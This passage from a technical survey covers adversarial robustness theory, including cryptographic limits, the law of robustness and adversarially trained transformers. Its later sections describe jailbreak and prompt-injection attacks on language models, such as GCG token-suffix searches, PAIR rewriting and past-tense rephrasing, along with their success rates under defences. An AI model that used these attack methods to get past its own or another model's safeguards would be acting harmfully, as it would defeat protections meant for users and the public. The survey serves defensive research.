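In that construction, the known efficient classifier tolerates only a constant number of changed bits. Degwekar and colleagues raised the tolerance to an eighth of all bits by using error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that damaged data can be repaired. Their version assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is the weakest assumption in common use in cryptography. They also constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists, but no efficient program can run or learn it.

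If the cryptographic assumption holds, these results rule out a single polynomial-time guarantee that covers every distribution with an efficient robust classifier. They don't rule out a separation result on a family of distributions whose structure is easier to find. For example, the grouping method runs in polynomial time on cluster data because the inner products reveal the clusters.

It is less clear whether robust classifiers for real images can be learned efficiently. Degwekar and colleagues proved a converse, that any task with an efficient robust classifier but no efficient way to learn one would yield a one-way function. If the task also had some further natural properties, it would yield a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised to get encryption out of image classification, so they suggest that efficient robust learners for natural tasks probably exist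 but nobody has found them yet.

This argument for optimism is reasonable but not strong. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, so a natural task could produce one without contradiction. The converse also uses a demanding definition of hardness, under which a single efficient attacker must defeat every efficient learner. A task could fail to meet that definition and still be too hard in practice.

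### How large the network has to be

The last limit concerns the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), considered networks that fit noisy training labels more closely than any true pattern would allow. If such a network has $p$ parameters and fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

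ignoring logarithms and scaling the inputs to length about 1. A smooth fit therefore needs around $nd$ parameters, far more than the $n$ or so that are enough to fit the labels at all. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a slowly changing function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data in high dimensions have this property. If the labels are random, the probability that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ fits all $n$ of them is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. Networks with $p$ parameters amount to roughly $e^p$ different functions, so one of them can fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. Rearranging gives the bound on $L$.

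The proof also covers mixtures of isoperimetric distributions, so Gaussian clusters qualify. In Section 2, ten neurons were enough for a robust network in the cluster model. That network has about 31,000 parameters, far fewer than the $nd\approx3$ million given by 1,000 examples in 3072 dimensions. The law doesn't apply there because it requires noisy labels, and in the cluster model the input practically determines the label.

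If someone flipped 5% of the labels, a ten-neuron network could fit all the labels only with a large Lipschitz constant, if at all. The decoupled network would get the flipped examples wrong and stay as robust as before. The law therefore applies to structured data, but only for algorithms that fit the noise. The decoupled network's certificate of 8.8 also shows that a large Lipschitz constant doesn't prove a network is fragile.

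*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to networks with several outputs and to data from a Markov chain, among other cases. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for any distribution on a bounded region. This bound is very weak in high dimensions; for CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004.

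Bubeck and Sellke called the link between their law and robustness on new data a "fantastic open problem", which More and colleagues later took up. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, their bound stayed at order $n^{1/d}$ when they allowed for perturbations. For only those functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depended on the perturbation radius. Both results are lower bounds on how fast a function must change if it overfits noisy labels, so they apply equally to gradient descent and its competitors.

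## Do the guarantees reach transformers and large models?

Current language models are transformers. A transformer reads a sequence of items, such as the words of a prompt, and repeatedly updates each item using information from the others, a step called attention. The theorems on adversarial training described here apply to transformers with a simpler, linear version of attention, so they don't cover the language models people use. In that setting, one of the theorems separates adversarial training from gradient descent.

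### Robust classification learned from a prompt

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied in-context learning, in which a trained transformer picks up a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In each task, the transformer has to tell two Gaussian clouds apart. An input with label $y=\pm1$ is

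$$x=y\,Ua,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma),$$

where the rotation $U$ is random and differs between tasks, while $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ stay the same. The prompt contains $N$ labelled examples and an unlabelled query. An attacker can move the query by a Euclidean distance of up to $r$ but can't touch the examples.

The examples and the query are the columns of a matrix $Z$, with the labels in the bottom row. Each of the $L$ layers computes

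$$Z\ \leftarrow\ Z+\frac1N\,P\,Z M Z^\top Q\,Z,$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are trainable and $M$ prevents the columns from drawing on the query. Ordinary attention would also apply a softmax. The bottom entry of the query's column is the score $f$. Training on $T$ tasks, with $D_t$ as the examples of task $t$, minimises

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le r}\ \ell\big(y_t f(x_t+\Delta;D_t)\big).$$

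The score is linear in the query, so the worst perturbation has the same kind of formula as in Section 5, and the inner maximisation can be solved exactly.

The most robust classifier for such a task, among all possible classifiers, has the weight vector

$$U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where}\quad \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|=r.$$

Without an attacker, $\tau=0$ and the best weight for each feature is the feature's mean divided by its variance. This favours features that vary little, even if they are weak. A larger radius raises $\tau$ and shifts the weights towards strong features.

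For example, suppose one feature has mean 3 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.3 and variance 0.001. With $\tau=0$, the weights are $(3,300)$. The clean error is nearly zero, but an attacker with radius 1 can flip the sign of the second feature and make the classifier wrong almost every time. For radius 1, $\tau$ is about 0.47 and the weights are $(2.05,0.64)$. The error under attack falls to 2.0%, while the clean error rises to 0.1%.

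A linear transformer can build these weights because its layers can multiply $\mu$ by $\Sigma$. Two layers can produce $2.14\mu-1.46\Sigma\mu$, the robust weight vector in the example. Kumano's result requires at least as many layers as there are different variances among the features with nonzero mean. Any bounded weights that minimise the adversarial loss then come within order $1/\sqrt T+1/N$ of the lowest possible robust error on a new task. If there are at least two such variances, minimising the ordinary loss instead leaves a constant gap from the lowest possible robust error, even with unlimited tasks and examples. This gap is about 98 percentage points in the example.

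This differs from the result in Section 5, where adversarial training with Euclidean perturbations led to the same linear classifier as gradient descent. That result assumed separable training data, on which the weights grow without bound. Gaussian clouds overlap, so the best weights are finite and the attack changes their direction.

### Does training find the robust transformer?

The optimality theorem applies to global minimisers, which gradient descent may not find. Kumano proves convergence only for two layers and at most two distinct variances, with every matrix fixed except the last $Q$. The score is then linear in that matrix's entries, up to a constant, so the worst-case loss is convex. If the weights stay bounded, running gradient flow for time $s$ adds a term of order $1/s$ to the error bound.

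The convergence theorem also allows a training radius of zero, so it covers ordinary gradient flow. In the two-feature example, ordinary gradient flow approaches the fragile weights $(3,300)$, while adversarial gradient flow approaches the robust ones. Both use the same tasks and network, so the comparison meets the first two tests from Section 1. For the third, a polynomial bound on the number of steps should be fairly routine to prove because of convexity, but Kumano doesn't state one, and the hidden constants can depend on the dimension.

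As with the clusters in Section 4, someone who knows the structure of the data could skip training and write a short program that estimates the mean and covariance from the prompt and computes the robust weights directly. The new tasks are also only rotations of the old ones. Kumano used generative AI tools for critical parts of the proofs and reports checking all of them independently. The paper dates from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

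In simulations with 100 dimensions and ten different variances, ordinary training on 1,000 tasks with 1,000 examples per prompt gave 98.4% clean accuracy and 45.1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 94.0% but raised robust accuracy to 77.6%. Longer prompts could make the ordinarily trained model less robust. Its robust accuracy fell from 63.5% with ten examples to 39.6% with 500, though it varied a lot between runs. Adversarially trained models with only two layers were already close to optimal, so the depth condition is sufficient but not necessary.

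Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention to distinguish pairs of image classes not seen in training. Each image was summarised as a vector of 512 numbers, which an attacker could shift by a distance of up to about 2.3.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
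| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

These are large improvements, but a model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on such tasks under any attack. The adversarially trained model scores only slightly above that on Tiny ImageNet, but clearly above it on Caltech-256.

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) had earlier proved a weaker result for a single linear layer. Its features had only two possible strengths, and its tasks were not rotated. It bounded the average of $yf$ under attack, which doesn't determine accuracy. If $yf$ is 10 on half the inputs and $-1$ on the other half, the average is 4.5, but the classifier is right only half the time. The experiments used single-layer linear transformers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

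Both papers found that robustness reduces clean accuracy somewhat and requires many examples. Kumano's later paper proves that, under certain conditions, one example in the prompt is enough for nearly optimal clean predictions, while nearly optimal robust predictions need on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples. This matches what Schmidt and colleagues found for training examples (Section 8).

### What changes for language models

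The usual concern for language models is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks are harder to analyse than attacks on image classifiers for three reasons.

Prompts consist of discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a request. PGD can't take a small step from one token to another, so attackers use heuristic searches. A standard one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose promising token swaps. The guarantee for PGD in Section 7 doesn't apply to GCG.

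There is also no agreed measure of distance that separates harmless changes from harmful ones. If each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, any two different tokens are $\sqrt2$ apart, so swapping "a" for "the" counts as much as swapping "safe" for "deadly". Rewording a whole sentence changes many tokens but may leave its meaning intact. Andriushchenko's 2025 slides, *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, give requests rephrased in the past tense as an example of how brittle refusals are. He considers guarantees possible for perturbations with bounded norm, but asks what a meaningful guarantee for a language model would look like.

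Finally, the property to protect is a behaviour. A harmful answer can take countless forms, and researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. A model that refuses everything would be perfectly robust and useless, so training has to balance safety against usefulness. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, minimise

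$$\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{safe answer}\mid x,s^*)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{good answer}\mid x')\big],$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $x'$ is a normal one and $s^*$ is a suffix (a string of tokens added at the end). The attack chooses $s^*$ to make one particular harmful answer as likely as possible.

The attack and the loss measure the probabilities of different answers, so this is not quite the minimisation of a maximum from Section 1. A low worst-case loss there limited the share of inputs that any attack could fool, but even a perfect search wouldn't guarantee that here, because a different suffix might produce a harmful answer that the search didn't target.

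### Training on short attacks to resist long ones

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but searching for them during training takes a lot of computation. Fu and colleagues used a one-layer linear transformer to analyse how long the training suffixes need to be. The transformer is given $N$ clean examples, followed by $M$ examples whose inputs an attacker has perturbed, and must predict $y=\langle w,x\rangle$ for a query, where the vector $w$ changes from task to task. They replaced the worst-case loss with a simpler upper bound and proved that gradient flow on this bound converges from suitable starting weights.

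Let $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ be the numbers of perturbed examples in training and in the later attack. If both are at most of order $N$ and each perturbation can have length of order $\sqrt d$, the error under attack is at most

$$O(d)+O\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big)+O\Big(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big).$$

For a fixed $N$, the last term stays the same if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$. Resisting an attack suffix four times as long would therefore require training suffixes only twice as long.

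However, the theorem can't show that adversarial training does better than ignoring the prompt. Before simplification, its bound on the error is always above $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the inputs. A model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero has an error of only $\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ under any attack. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it also doesn't prove that the true error depends on the square root.

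The experiments are more informative. Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on every model, with correlations above 0.7, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths in the attack and in training. Training on 20 tokens cut the success rate by at least 30% in all the suffix experiments. For Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50 tokens.

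This correlation isn't evidence for the square root in particular, because other ratios that grow with the attack length and shrink with the training length would probably correlate too. For suffix attacks other than GCG, the correlation was often weak or absent. Fu and colleagues attribute some of these cases to attacks that almost never succeeded after training, and others to poor generalisation from training on a single attack.

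Longer training suffixes also didn't reliably help against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR succeeded 84% of the time before adversarial training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones. Suffix length is a plausible measure of the strength of suffix attacks, but it doesn't measure the distance between prompts in general.

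*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens (2024)* reports experiments on eight-layer transformers with the GPT-2 design. Longer prompts could make these models more robust when an attacker changed a fixed number of examples, but not when the attacker changed a fixed proportion of them.

### Perturbing embeddings instead of tokens

A language model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Continuous adversarial training perturbs these vectors with PGD, which avoids the search over tokens. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, asked why this should protect against attacks made of real tokens. They added an embedding matrix to the linear regression model and again replaced the loss with an upper bound. If training perturbs the embeddings by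 up to $\epsilon$ and the attacker later perturbs $M$ of the inputs by up to $\rho$, the error is at most

$$O\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions.

The bound falls as $\epsilon$ grows, and Fu and Wang take this to explain why the method works. But in their formula for the trained model, a larger $\epsilon$ also shrinks every prediction towards zero if the embedding matrix stays the same. The bound could therefore improve simply because the model's output depends less on the prompt, which would make the model insensitive to attacks but also less useful.

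The experiments covered six open models from 2023 and 2024. The win rate is the length-adjusted share of a model's answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model. Each cell shows the value before and after continuous adversarial training.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
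| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

Training the 7B and 8B models took about 15 minutes each, compared with 9 to 20 hours for the token-based training of Fu and colleagues, although the set-ups differ. The protection also extended to rewritten requests. However, every model became less useful. All six had been better than the reference model, but four became worse than it, with win rates below 50%. Mistral-7B declined the most and ended up far worse than the reference model.

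Fu and Wang then added a penalty that keeps the singular values close together, as their bound suggests. On Vicuna-7B this raised the win rate from 37% to 65% while letting slightly more attacks through, but on Llama-3.1-8B the win rate fell from 46% to 30%. They also lowered the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself make a model more useful and less robust. Changing the strength of the penalty made little difference. These experiments therefore support the theory only weakly.

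### How well adversarial training works today

Kumano still counts adversarial training among the most reliable defences for image classifiers, because stronger attacks have broken many of the alternatives that need less computation. Public benchmarks such as RobustBench address this problem by testing different defences against the same attacks. The main practical complaint is that adversarial training takes too much computation, since developers generally have to repeat it for every new task.

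*How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (2025)* proposes putting a trained preprocessor in front of an unchanged image model. Its theorem bounds the adversarial loss on a new task by a combination of the clean loss and a contrastive loss, which the preprocessor can reduce. This could avoid adversarial training of the large model, but the size of the bound still depends on how well the preprocessor works under attack.

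Adversarial training clearly lowers the success rate of known attacks on language models, but some still succeed. Measured success rates also put no upper limit on how often a new attack could succeed. AISI notes that adversarial training can generalise poorly and harm ordinary capabilities, and lists perturbing a model's internal activations as a possible alternative.

### The open questions in AISI's agenda

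AISI asks whether telling a model to check its own output provably enlarges the set of safe inputs, compared with standard adversarial training. If the check can only turn an answer into a refusal, the safe set can't shrink. It grows if the check catches some of the prompts that get past the model. If an attack gets past the model 10% of the time and the check misses a tenth of those cases, the overall success rate is 1%. If the check misses all of them, the rate stays at 10%.

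The cluster model from Section 2 gives a reason for caution, because a single perturbation there works against every network that gradient flow might converge to. A second network trained the same way would therefore miss the same attacks. But a language model can also inspect its own answer, which the attacker controls only indirectly. The two-layer theory doesn't include this step, so it can't establish whether inspecting the answer would catch the attacks.

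AISI also asks for a bound on the remaining probability of a jailbreak, based on compression or on PAC-Bayes theory, which limits a model's error by how far training moved it from a starting point fixed in advance. A simple compression bound shows what this would take. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model in a way that $b$ bits can describe, and no attack works on any of $n$ randomly drawn training requests. With 95% confidence, the share of new requests from the same source on which some attack works is then at most

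$$\frac{b\ln2+3}{n}.$$

If the change consists of a million 8-bit numbers, bounding the failure rate at 1% takes about 550 million requests. Testing the finished model on 300 fresh requests without a failure gives the same bound, because the model does not depend on those requests.

Both calculations assume that someone can tell whether any attack works on a request, which requires solving the inner maximisation. This is a bigger obstacle than the statistics. A test that uses only GCG gives a bound that covers only GCG attacks. The bound also applies to requests drawn at random, while an attacker can search for the rare request on which the model fails.

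AISI also asks how much extra data, or how large a change to the weights, would provably rule out a harmful string found after deployment. In a two-layer ReLU network, a few extra neurons can correct the output near one bad input without affecting distant inputs, but this wouldn't remove a shared weakness like feature averaging. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and AISI wants to know how many malicious examples such an attack needs to force a given error rate. The regression model of Fu and colleagues is a natural starting point because it already counts corrupted examples, but it would need a bound that beats always predicting zero.

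Feature averaging itself might carry over to refusals. A single label, "refuse", covers requests about weapons, fraud and malware, much as one class covers several clusters. If training gives a model one averaged signal for all of them, an attacker could weaken that signal with small changes in many directions at once. Researchers could test this by training one model with a single refusal label and another with a separate label for each kind of harm, then comparing their resistance to the same attacks. The measurements from Section 3 would apply to the models' internal representations, which are continuous vectors, but distances between those vectors again don't measure how much an attacker has to change the prompt.

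The exact radii from the cluster model don't carry over to transformers, because they depend on perpendicular centres and a meaningful Euclidean distance between inputs. The margin theory also fits most of a language model's training poorly. It describes what happens after a network fits every example and its loss approaches zero, but text can often continue with any of several reasonable words, so the loss can't approach zero on varied text. Fine-tuning on a small set of refusals comes closer to that condition, but the existing theorems cover much simpler networks.
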